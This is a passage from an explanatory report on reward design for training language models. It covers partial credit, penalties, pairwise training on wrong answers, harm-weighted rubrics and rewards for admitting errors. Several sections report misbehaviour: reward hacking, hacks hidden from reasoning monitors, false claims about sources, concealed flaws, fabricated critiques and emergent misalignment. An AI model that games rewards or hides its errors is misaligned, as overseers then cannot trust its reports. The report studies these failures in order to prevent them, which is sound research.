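| Code | Maths | 88.8 (60.2) | 90.1 (61.7) |
| Maths | Maths | 89.3 (63.0) | 88.4 (61.5) |
| Maths | Code | 83.4 (47.0) | 83.9 (47.2) |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the subject it was trained on and slightly better on the other. Garg and colleagues conclude that it generalises better. But the test sets had only 196 code items and 157 maths items, so the lead of 90.1 over 88.8 is about two items. The experiment also tested only models that judge answers, not models that write them.

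Raising the baseline may change less than the example suggests, because a baseline that doesn't depend on the replies has no effect on the average update. Bay and Yearick use this standard result in their proof. Suppose a model writes "55 mg" half the time and "500 mg" the other half, with rewards of −1 and −2. With a baseline of 0, each "55 mg" in a group lowers the probability of that reply, but each "500 mg" lowers its own probability twice as strongly, which shifts probability to "55 mg". On average, "55 mg" gains exactly as much as it would with a baseline of −1.5, where its own advantage is positive. CoRPO's guarantee therefore covers each reply in each group, but a model that never produces the right answer should still drift towards the failures with the smallest penalties. Preventing that drift requires changing the rewards. This analysis leaves aside GRPO's division and its stabilising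 terms.

A finer ranking doesn't always help. When Garg and colleagues used CoRPO with ratings from 0 to 10, average accuracy on the training subject was 37%, compared with 56% with a four-point scale. However, the share of items judged correctly at least once in 16 attempts was two percentage points higher with the finer scale.

The reverse problem can arise when a trainer adds other rewards to the one for correctness. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a right reply can then have a negative advantage. If three right replies earn 1.5 each with a style bonus and a fourth right reply earns 1, the mean is 1.375, so training makes the fourth reply less likely.

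### Misgraded and lucky replies

When all the replies in a group are about equally good, small grading errors can decide which ones training encourages. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates that a grader that misjudges 5% of replies at random would give differing grades in 34% of groups with eight right replies. If the grader marks one of the eight wrong, GRPO gives that reply an advantage of −2.47 and each of the others +0.35. By the same arithmetic, if all eight replies are wrong and the grader mistakenly accepts one, that reply gets +2.47.

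Graded rewards have a similar weakness. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that noise in a judge's scores is most likely to flip the sign of a reply's advantage when the reply is near the group's mean. In the group with seven rewards of −1 and one of −2, each of the seven better replies is only 0.125 above the mean. If the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, each of these replies has about a 39% chance of getting the wrong sign. The chance is about 3% for the worst reply, which is 0.875 below the mean. A noisy judge can therefore still identify the worst failure in a group when it can't reliably order the rest.

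A right answer can also be a lucky guess. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that blind guessing on a four-option question would produce an average of four right answers in 16 attempts. If only one of the 16 is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87, whether the model reasoned or guessed. Each right reply in an evenly split group gets an advantage of 1. Their alternative gives right replies the same advantage in every group. With it, a very small model averaged 36.6% over eight maths benchmarks, compared with 34.2% with GRPO and 36.3% with DAPO.

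### Learning from penalties alone

A model can also learn from an all-wrong group without any ranking if the trainer gives each reply a reward of −1 and doesn't subtract the mean. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared training a model only on its wrong replies with training it only on its right ones. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved.

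| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right replies only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong replies only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with right replies at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalties alone did nearly as well as GRPO with one attempt. With 256 attempts they did better, because the model kept more of its variety. Training on right replies alone narrowed the model to a few solutions, and with 256 attempts it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the differences in the last column are small in absolute terms.)

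To explain how a model can learn from penalties, Zhu and colleagues worked out where the lost probability goes. Suppose the correct dose is 50 mg, and the model gives 50 mg a probability of 0.2, 55 mg 0.3 and 500 mg 0.5. If it writes 500 mg and is penalized, the update lowers the score for 500 mg in proportion to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It raises the score for 55 mg in proportion to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and for 50 mg in proportion to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The near-miss, 55 mg, gains more than the right answer because the model already gave it a higher probability. That probability would pass to 50 mg only if the model were later penalized for writing 55 mg. The right answer would gain almost nothing if its starting probability were close to zero.

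In theory, training on right replies alone and on wrong replies alone should produce the same update on average, because rewards of 1 and 0 differ from rewards of 0 and −1 only by a constant. The large differences in the table presumably come from factors the theory leaves out, such as small groups and several updates from each batch. By the same reasoning, when the model never solves a problem, equal penalties cancel out on average and only shift probability among the wrong answers.

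Heavy use of penalties can also make training unstable. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on wrong replies alone, but not when they also trained on right replies at a tenth of the weight. They mainly used Qwen models, which are already strong at maths, so other models may have fewer good alternatives to receive the probability taken from wrong replies.

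*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) describes how penalties can make a wrong reply more likely. Suppose one wrong reply has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.1, and each is penalized once. Most of the probability that the rare reply loses goes to the common one, which ends up more likely than before. Later in such training, overconfident wrong replies sometimes displaced right ones. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that extra weight on wrong replies also widened the gap between the probabilities computed by the training software and those computed by the software that generates the replies, and a wider gap can make training collapse. Its method therefore starts with more weight on probable wrong replies and reduces it over time.

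Reusing a stored collection of wrong answers is riskier still. *RIFT* (2026) shows that a simple penalty on the logarithm of an answer's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches 0, so training mostly suppresses answers that the model has already stopped giving. Training a model on its own fresh replies mostly avoids this problem, because the model rarely writes such answers.

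### Training on pairs of wrong answers

Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, made an early test of whether a model can learn from comparisons among wrong answers and nothing else. They used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which needs no reward and no group mean. The trainer collects pairs of replies in advance and labels one reply in each pair "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training then minimises

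loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))])

Here π is a reply's probability under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the original model, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The constant β sets how much a given change in probability affects the loss.

Suppose the chosen reply is "55 mg" and the rejected one is "500 mg". At the start of training, π equals π₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "55 mg" and halves that of "500 mg", the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it falls by the same amount if "55 mg" drops to half its original probability and "500 mg" drops to an eighth. DPO can therefore teach a model to prefer one wrong answer to another while making both less likely, and some of the lost probability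 may go to the right answer.

Yao and colleagues chose four tasks in which they could measure how wrong an answer is:

| Task | Measure of closeness |
|---|---|
| Filling three blanks in a knowledge puzzle | share of blanks filled correctly |
| Finding the shortest path in a network | how little the path exceeds the shortest one, relative to the longest possible |
| Writing a short biography | share of facts that Wikipedia passages support |
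| Answering common-sense questions | plausibility score from another model |

The researchers sampled ten answers to each question from Llama3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and used the answer key to remove the right ones. Someone training a model without an answer key couldn't remove them this way. Language models then ranked the remaining answers without access to the key or the measures of how close each answer was to the right one.

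Most of the judging methods did only slightly better than the 50% expected from chance, with an average accuracy of 55%. Preferring the longer answer did worse than chance. GPT-4o was 56% accurate when it compared two answers directly, and 62% when the researchers kept only the verdicts that stayed the same after they swapped the order of the answers. The best method, at 70.9%, had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 5 and kept only the tenth of pairs with the largest score gaps, which are the easiest to compare.

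GPT-4o was much worse at ranking its own mistakes than those of other models. On the knowledge puzzles, GPT-4o using the best method was 79% accurate on Llama3-8B's wrong answers and 84% on GPT-3.5's, but only 40% on its own. Llama3-8B, a much weaker model, ranked GPT-4o's wrong answers with 80% accuracy. Trainers would probably get better rankings of a model's wrong answers by using a different model as the judge.

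One simple method treated the more frequent of two wrong answers as the better one, and it chose correctly about 56% of the time. This is weak evidence that a model's common mistakes are slightly closer to the truth than its rare ones. If so, LENS, which penalises probable mistakes most, encourages exploration but also pushes the model slightly away from the better wrong answers.

### What the pairs taught

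Yao and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 4,000 pairs in each experiment. Averaged over tasks and judging methods, closeness among the remaining wrong answers rose by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy rose by 0.045, and calibration error fell by 0.044. They took confidence from the probability of the answer's text, not from a stated c. This table shows the results of the best judging method when all the answers came from Llama3-8B itself.

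| Task | Closeness | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge puzzles | 0.47 → 0.53 | 55.5% → 58.4% | 0.24 → 0.32 |
| Shortest paths | 0.75 → 0.85 | 14.2% → 29.2% | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| Biographies | 0.53 → 0.68 | 2.7% → 7.5% | 0.58 → 0.56 |
| Common sense | 0.31 → 0.36 | 66.9% → 68.1% | 0.05 → 0.02 |

Without training on any right answers, the model became twice as accurate at finding shortest paths. The gains elsewhere were smaller, and no test set had more than about 60 questions. The gains in accuracy barely carried over to unfamiliar tasks. On another common-sense test and another network problem, closeness rose by 0.118 on average, but accuracy by only 0.002.

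More accurate rankings mostly did not produce better models. When Yao and colleagues ranked the pairs by the actual measures of closeness, which removed the judge's errors, the model's accuracy rose by about 0.04 or 0.05 on average. Rankings from the best judge, which got 29% of its comparisons wrong, raised it by 0.06 to 0.07. Across all the experiments, the accuracy of the rankings had a weak positive link with closeness and no significant link with the model's accuracy or calibration. The biographies were the only case where more accurate rankings clearly went with better results on all three measures.

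One explanation is that the best judge kept only pairs with large gaps, and a model may learn more from a few clear contrasts than from many fine distinctions. Another is that much of the benefit doesn't come from the ranking. If DPO lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, a model could improve by becoming less likely to give wrong answers, much as it does in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Training on the same pairs, but with the preferred answer in each chosen at random, would help to separate the two explanations.

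Right answers are still better to train on when they are available. For every task except the biographies, Yao and colleagues also trained on pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and on an equal mix of these and all-wrong pairs. The table gives the improvements averaged over those three tasks. For the first two rows, GPT-4o compared the wrong answers directly.

| Training pairs | Source of answers | Closeness | Accuracy | Reduction in calibration error |
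|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong over wrong | Llama3-8B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Mixture | Llama3-8B | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Right over wrong | Llama3-8B | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Right over wrong | all three models | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Right-over-wrong pairs gave the largest gain in accuracy of any method, 0.134. The mixture gave the largest improvement in calibration, 0.107, but wrong-over-wrong pairs alone did almost as well. Yao and colleagues suggest that ordinary preference training harms calibration because it never teaches a model to distinguish between degrees of wrongness. The figures fit that idea, although results for individual tasks vary widely.

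Later work has examined which wrong answers are most useful for training. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near-misses teach a model much more than random wrong answers do. It then trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning and uses those answers to improve the original model. This approach treats near-misses as examples to avoid, whereas partial credit would reward them.

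### Rankings without a reliable answer key

Yao and colleagues used an answer key to remove the right answers. Without one, a trainer could rank a right answer below a wrong one without noticing. Some methods replace the key with a majority vote among the model's own replies. *TRUER* (2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 replies share a wrong answer, 10 are right and 4 have other wrong answers. The 18 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, so training makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. The next vote is then even more likely to pick the same wrong answer. Rejecting the majority answer stops this, but if every other reply still earns 0, the group again provides no training signal, so the trainer also has to find the right answer among the minority replies.

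Using human experts doesn't remove the difficulty, because they can prefer one answer to another for many reasons. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' choices between pairs of medical answers with the same clinicians' ratings of those answers on several safety criteria. Depending on the criterion, 39% to 46% of the chosen answers scored no higher than the rejected ones. In about 20% of the choices, the preferred answer scored no higher on any criterion. Many of these cases may be ties between two equally safe answers. Even so, a trainer can learn little about safety from a vote for "55 mg" over "500 mg" if the clinician might have preferred the first answer because it was better written.

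## Penalties scaled to the harm an error does

A clinician's vote for "55 mg" over "500 mg" doesn't show how much worse the second answer would be for a patient. A trainer who wants that information in the reward needs a table of costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out how to make decisions with one. The table gives a cost for each answer under each possible truth, and the best answer is the one with the lowest expected cost:

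expected cost of an answer = sum over possible truths of (probability of that truth) × (cost of the answer if it is true)

Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability that a patient needs 500 mg of a drug and a 40% probability that the patient needs 50 mg. The penalty for wrongly giving 500 mg is 100, but the penalty for wrongly giving 50 mg is only 5, because a doctor can raise the dose later.

| Answer | Cost if 500 mg is right (60%) | Cost if 50 mg is right (40%) | Expected cost |
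|---|---|---|---|
| "500 mg" | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| "50 mg" | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The model should answer "50 mg", even though that answer is probably wrong. It should answer "500 mg" only if the probability that this is correct is above 100/105, or about 95%. Elkan's own example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

A uniform error penalty can make the model abstain, but it can't make a less likely answer better than the likeliest one. Only the relative sizes of the penalties matter, since multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the best answer unchanged. The trainer therefore has to judge how many underdoses are as bad as one overdose, but not how bad either is in absolute terms.

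"I don't know" needs its own row in the table. It is the best choice if its penalty is 2 whichever dose is right, but "50 mg" is still best if that penalty is 10. Elkan advises measuring every outcome from the same baseline, the situation before the decision. A score of 0 for abstaining then means that the patient is no worse off without an answer, which may be false.

Building these penalties into the reward makes the model's answers less honest. The trained model would give "50 mg" as its answer even though it assigns a higher probability to 500 mg, and a user could easily mistake the cautious answer for the model's best guess. Elkan recommends learning the probabilities in the ordinary way and applying the penalties afterwards. His reason was technical (changing the mix of training examples had little effect on the standard methods of the time), but the same separation would help here.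 A trainer could use a proper scoring rule to get honest probabilities, then apply the penalties in a later step.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards can cancel the size of these penalties, just as it can with a uniform penalty. A trainer who wants more harmful errors to count for more across questions has to leave that division out.

### OpenAI's safe-completion training

OpenAI has used severity in training for a different kind of failure, replies that help someone do harm. Its earlier models learned to comply with a request or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5 instead. One grading model gives the reply a safety score s, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance. Mild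 and borderline violations fall in between. A second grading model scores helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1, and gives credit for safe alternatives and well-explained refusals. The reward is

reward = h × s

Worse violations therefore lose more reward, but only up to a point, because every definite violation gets 0, however dangerous it is. A mild violation can also get a higher reward than a safe refusal. With invented scores for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), a very helpful reply that bends the policy (h = 0.9, s = 0.5) gets 0.45, and a bare refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) gets 0.1. A safe reply with useful alternatives (h = 0.6, s = 1) gets 0.6, more than either.

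Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two models that differed only in their safety training, one using safe-completions and the other refusal training. Human reviewers compared the models' replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 33% fewer of the safe-completion model's replies clearly unsafe, and found its reply more helpful 53% of the time, against 30% for the other model's.

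The differences were larger between two released models, o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking. The share of clearly unsafe replies was half as large for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. But GPT-5 Thinking is newer and more capable, so its training method may explain only part of that drop.

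Even the matched pair doesn't isolate the effect of grading by severity, because safe-completion training also rewards helpful alternatives. A model trained to offer general safety advice will probably do less harm when it is wrong. Training a third model with s rounded to 0 or 1 would show how much the intermediate scores add.

### Adding up points for medical advice

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades replies in 5,000 health conversations. Doctors wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each conversation, with positive points for desirable content and negative points for undesirable content. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop HealthBench, and that models' worst-case performance was a third lower than their average performance suggests.

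In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics of this kind for training. A judge model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. A second version, in which the judge reads the rubric and gives the reply a single rating, did better overall. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, scored 34.8% on unseen prompts when the reward used the doctors' rubrics, 35.9% when it used rubrics that a model had written from reference answers, and 23.9% when it was a judge's rating made without a rubric or reference answer.

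Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning an error to avoid. These labels did not improve the HealthBench score, which stayed at 37.2% without the pitfalls and rose to 38.8% without the importance labels. The researchers suggest that good pitfalls are hard for a model to write because they require anticipating how another model will fail. A change in rare, severe errors might also not show up in the overall score.

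One of their rubrics shows how adding up points can score a dangerous answer above a safe one. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer is only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The safe dose earns 5 of the 22 positive points. A reply that recommends the full 780 mEq can earn 5 points for the formula, 3 for using the patient's data and 2 for interpreting the test results. It loses 1 point for ignoring the risk, which leaves 9, compared with 5 for a reply that says only "150 mEq over four hours".

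For training with weighted sums, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these points with weights of 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. This narrows the gap, but the dangerous reply still earns more than the safe one, 2.0 to 1.9.

Most rubrics put far more weight on what a reply should contain than on what it should avoid. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a reply for containing something, while 8.6% went to checking that its claims were true or that it left something out. In HealthBench, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%.

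Mahmoud and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, using a strong judge model. Three leading models compared its replies from before and after training. They preferred the new replies on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the old ones on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 and factual correctness fell by 0.85. The new replies were longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The researchers did not test whether a different balance of rubric weights would have prevented this, so the link with the rubric's design is only a correlation.

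### Vetoes

A veto stops good work elsewhere from making up for a dangerous error. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) uses one in a simulated emergency department, where a model looks up records, orders tests and arranges transfers. The reward is the share of criteria that the model meets, but it drops to 0 if the model fails any safety-critical criterion. Of the 2,255 criteria, 515 are marked safety-critical. Models often met 10 of a task's 11 criteria but scored 0 because the one they missed was safety-critical.

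A veto prevents the trade-off but brings back the main weakness of a binary reward. On tasks with many steps, Claude Opus 4.6 met every criterion in 1% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in none. They typically met 40% to 60% of the criteria on these tasks but nearly always failed a safety-critical one. In training, almost every attempt in such a group would score zero, so the reward would not distinguish an attempt with one error from an attempt with ten.

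Many of the criteria also forbid an action, such as ordering a blood thinner for a patient who may have a torn aorta, so a model can satisfy them by doing nothing. In a pilot of 60 attempts at tasks that called for restraint, models met 92.9% of these prohibitions. Suppose a task has ten criteria, and four of them, including all the safety-critical ones, are prohibitions. A model that does nothing scores 0.4, while one that treats the patient well but places a single forbidden order scores 0. Dent warns that the reward isn't safe for training as it stands.

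*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools safely, limits the veto to part of the score. Its rubric has several dimensions, and an agent that breaks a strict rule in one of them gets a penalty score for that whole dimension. The reward is a weighted average of the dimensions, so good scores on the others can partly offset the penalty.

A large deduction is another compromise. In the bicarbonate rubric, taking off 10 points for recommending the full dose would put the dangerous reply at 0, below the safe reply's score of 5. Unlike a veto, the deduction would still let the trainer rank one dangerous reply above another.

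### Who decides what an error costs

All of these schemes need someone to judge how bad each error is. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) has graders of AI-written clinical notes sort errors into three levels. An error is critical if a competent doctor might act differently because of it, or if it removes a safeguard, such as a record of an allergy. It is supporting if it only weakens the note as a record, and peripheral otherwise. By these criteria, "500 mg" is clearly a critical error, while whether "55 mg" is critical depends on the medicine.

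When a grader can't decide between two grades, the rule is to choose the lower one. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) does the opposite. Its clinicians rated harmful recommendations on a World Health Organization scale from no harm to death, and when two disagreed, the researchers kept the more severe rating. Either rule can suit a study, but in training the choice would change the penalties for the errors that experts find hardest to grade.

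Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less damage than making up an elevator's capacity. The direction of an error can matter too, since overstating the capacity is more dangerous than understating it. The harm also depends on the setting. A wrong dose that does little damage in a student's revision notes could be disastrous on a prescription. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt, which lets someone who knows the setting choose it. A hospital could state a table of penalties for different errors instead of a single penalty, although models have so far responded only partly to stated penalties.

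High penalties can also teach a model to stop answering. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest an error penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, five times the penalty at which their puzzle-solving model stopped answering altogether.

Abstaining can also hurt patients. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) graded models' advice on real medical consultations and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was safer than no advice. Most of the severe errors were omissions, where the model failed to recommend something the patient needed.

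*IatroBench* (2026) scored harm from omissions separately from harm caused by what the models said. Average omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across six models, while the other kind stayed below 0.5 for four of them and was about 0.6 for the other two. (A Claude Opus model graded the replies and was also one of the six, so its own low score deserves some suspicion.)

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that model judges tend to overlook what a note leaves out. A harm-based reward that relies on such a judge would penalise a wrong dose but often fail to penalise a missing warning, so the model being trained could raise its reward by saying less.

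Dangerous cases may also be too rare to affect training much. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical model on simulated patients. The model could ask for test results, with a small penalty for each, before choosing a treatment, and the reward depended partly on how good that treatment was for the patient. When only the final outcome counted, average reward often rose while results for rare high-risk patients got worse. In one case of severe abdominal pain, the ideal policy asked for four findings, but the trained model chose a treatment after one.

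In the diagnosis task, giving extra credit for questions that reduced uncertainty prevented this collapse across three training runs. However, the test set contained only two high-risk cases, so it provides very little evidence about the patients who matter most.

### Wrong advice that changes behaviour elsewhere

Reinforcing a wrong answer may do more than harm the person asking. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. For each field, they generated 6,000 questions and sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and were harder to spot.

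Each model then answered 44 unrelated questions. Models trained on either kind of wrong answer often gave malicious or unethical replies, a result known as emergent misalignment, while models trained on correct answers did not. For example, after training on wrong car advice, a model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment on average than training on obviously wrong ones. Obviously wrong answers led to more absurd or satirical replies, and subtly wrong ones led to fewer recommendations of illegal acts. Wang and colleagues counted absurd replies as incoherent and resampled them, which may explain some of the small difference in misalignment.

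Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, found that in finance and law, but not in health, subtle errors damaged moral alignment more than obvious ones. The paper contradicts itself about how much harm small amounts of wrong data do, so it adds little support for scaling penalties to harm.

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to the many kinds of characters the model learned from its original training text, including toxic and sarcastic ones. Giving bad advice fits those characters, so training on bad advice strengthens them, along with their other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar characters in four open models to web pages about villains and domination. Training on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs based on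 the same content did. This result is more relevant to reward training because rewarded replies are also answers to questions.

Wang and colleagues produced the effect with rewards alone. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned on unrelated questions too. That grader scored wrong answers above right ones, whereas partial credit still ranks right answers first, so the experiment doesn't show that rewarding "55 mg, certain" would make a model malicious. The risk seems greatest on questions where the model never finds the right answer, because training can reward only wrong answers there.

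The share of wrong answers in the training data also matters. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong. For insecure code, it appeared at 75%. A few hundred correct examples reversed the effect in a model trained on insecure code, so regularly including correct answers in training may offer some protection.

A table of harms wouldn't predict this misalignment. A trainer would give wrong answers to maths questions a low penalty because they rarely hurt anyone, but the wrong-answer sets in all eight fields caused similar amounts of misalignment.

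## Rewarding a model for admitting an error

Suppose a user asks a model to look up a dose in a medicine's leaflet. The file won't open, so the model answers from memory: "50 mg, according to the leaflet. I'm 90% sure." The dose is right, and the confidence may be well calibrated if the model remembers nine doses in ten correctly. But the model never read the leaflet, so its claim about the source is false.

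A training signal can separately reward a model for being right, for being calibrated, and for reporting truthfully on its own work. Stating a confidence or abstaining indicates how likely an answer is to be right, while an admission describes what the model did to produce it, such as skipping a check, inventing a number or leaving a gap in a proof.

Models that hide their mistakes are a practical problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The reports include cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, according to Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*.

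### How a reward can favour concealment

Suppose sound work earns 1 and flawed work earns 0, and the model also reports whether its work has a flaw. Each cell of this table gives the reward when the trainer grades only the answer, followed by the reward when the trainer deducts half a point for reporting a flaw.

| | Reports a flaw | Reports no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed work | 0, or −0.5 with the penalty | 0 in both cases |
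| Sound work | 1, or 0.5 with the penalty | 1 in both cases |

When the reward depends only on the answer, the two columns are identical, so a reply earns the same reward whether it admits a flaw or conceals it. With the penalty, concealing the flaw earns more. If two replies in a group admit a flaw and two conceal one, the mean reward is −0.25. Each concealing reply then has an advantage of +0.25, so training makes such replies more likely.

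A trainer can create this penalty by accident. A grader that looks only at the dose gives the leaflet reply full marks. If the model had truthfully added "I couldn't open the leaflet", a grader that reads the whole reply might mark it down for not following the instruction, even though the model did the same work.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Google found an accident of this kind in one of its own training runs. A penalty for taking shortcuts (reward hacks) had also applied to the model's reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

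*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall overstates how much the model concealed. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, then every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have quadrupled from 11 to 46, but open ones would have fallen by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80. The model was still mentioning most of its hacks, though apparently in fewer words.

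In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, but not that it caused more hacking, because models often discover more shortcuts as training goes on. The run was small, was not part of any production model, and concerned private reasoning rather than admissions to a user. Still, anyone watching only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was disappearing when it was probably increasing.

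### Grading a proof and the model's review of it

Removing the penalty only makes the reward the same again for admitted and concealed errors. To rank an admitted error above a concealed one, the trainer has to reward the admission. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company DeepSeek, did this for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their grading model, the verifier, gives a proof a score s of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

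When they asked a model to write a proof and review it in the same reply, it tended to claim that the proof was correct, even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore had the model finish each reply with a review and a score of its own, s′, and rewarded both parts:

reward = format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m)

Here "format" checks that the reply has the required layout, and m grades the review by whether the flaws it lists exist and justify the score. With a correct layout and full marks for m, the rewards are:

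| Verifier's score | Model claims 1 | Model claims 0.5 | Model claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The truthful claim earns the most in every row. A false claim would probably also lose marks on m, which would widen the gap.

The weights matter because a model could write a worthless proof on purpose and receive a reward of 0.24 for admitting it. Suppose an honest attempt has probability p of being perfect and is otherwise worthless. If p is below a half, the model does best to claim a score of 0, and its average reward is 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p), or 0.24 + 0.52p. This is more than 0.24 whenever p is above 0, so the model does better to make an honest attempt. If the two weights were swapped, the average would be 0.76 − 0.52p, and the model would do better to fail deliberately and admit it, for a reward of 0.76.

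This reward doesn't calibrate the model, because the absolute difference between the scores is a linear scoring rule, which isn't proper. It rewards a truthful verdict but gives the model no way to express its confidence.

Shao and colleagues added the quality grade m because the verifier could earn full marks in its own training by predicting the right score for a flawed proof while listing flaws that didn't exist. Grading the listed flaws as well raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate.

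The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked these proofs. The model found them through a large search that started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 reviews of each proof, so the scores don't show how much the reward for self-review contributed.

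A test on shortlisted Olympiad problems is more informative. The model made 32 attempts at each problem, and the proofs it scored highest were much better than average. This suggests that it could tell its better proofs from its worse ones, although the verifier that judged them had also helped to train the model. Other researchers have since worked on the grader, as in *ProofVerifier* (2026), a framework for checking proofs written in ordinary language.

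### Confessions

DeepSeek's method combines the proof and the review in a single reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that rewards an answer separately from the model's report on it. The model writes this report, called a confession, in response to a system message that follows its answer. It lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, analyses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

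A separate grader scores the confession for honesty alone. That score affects only the confession, so admitting a violation can't lower the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets additional reward for admitting it.

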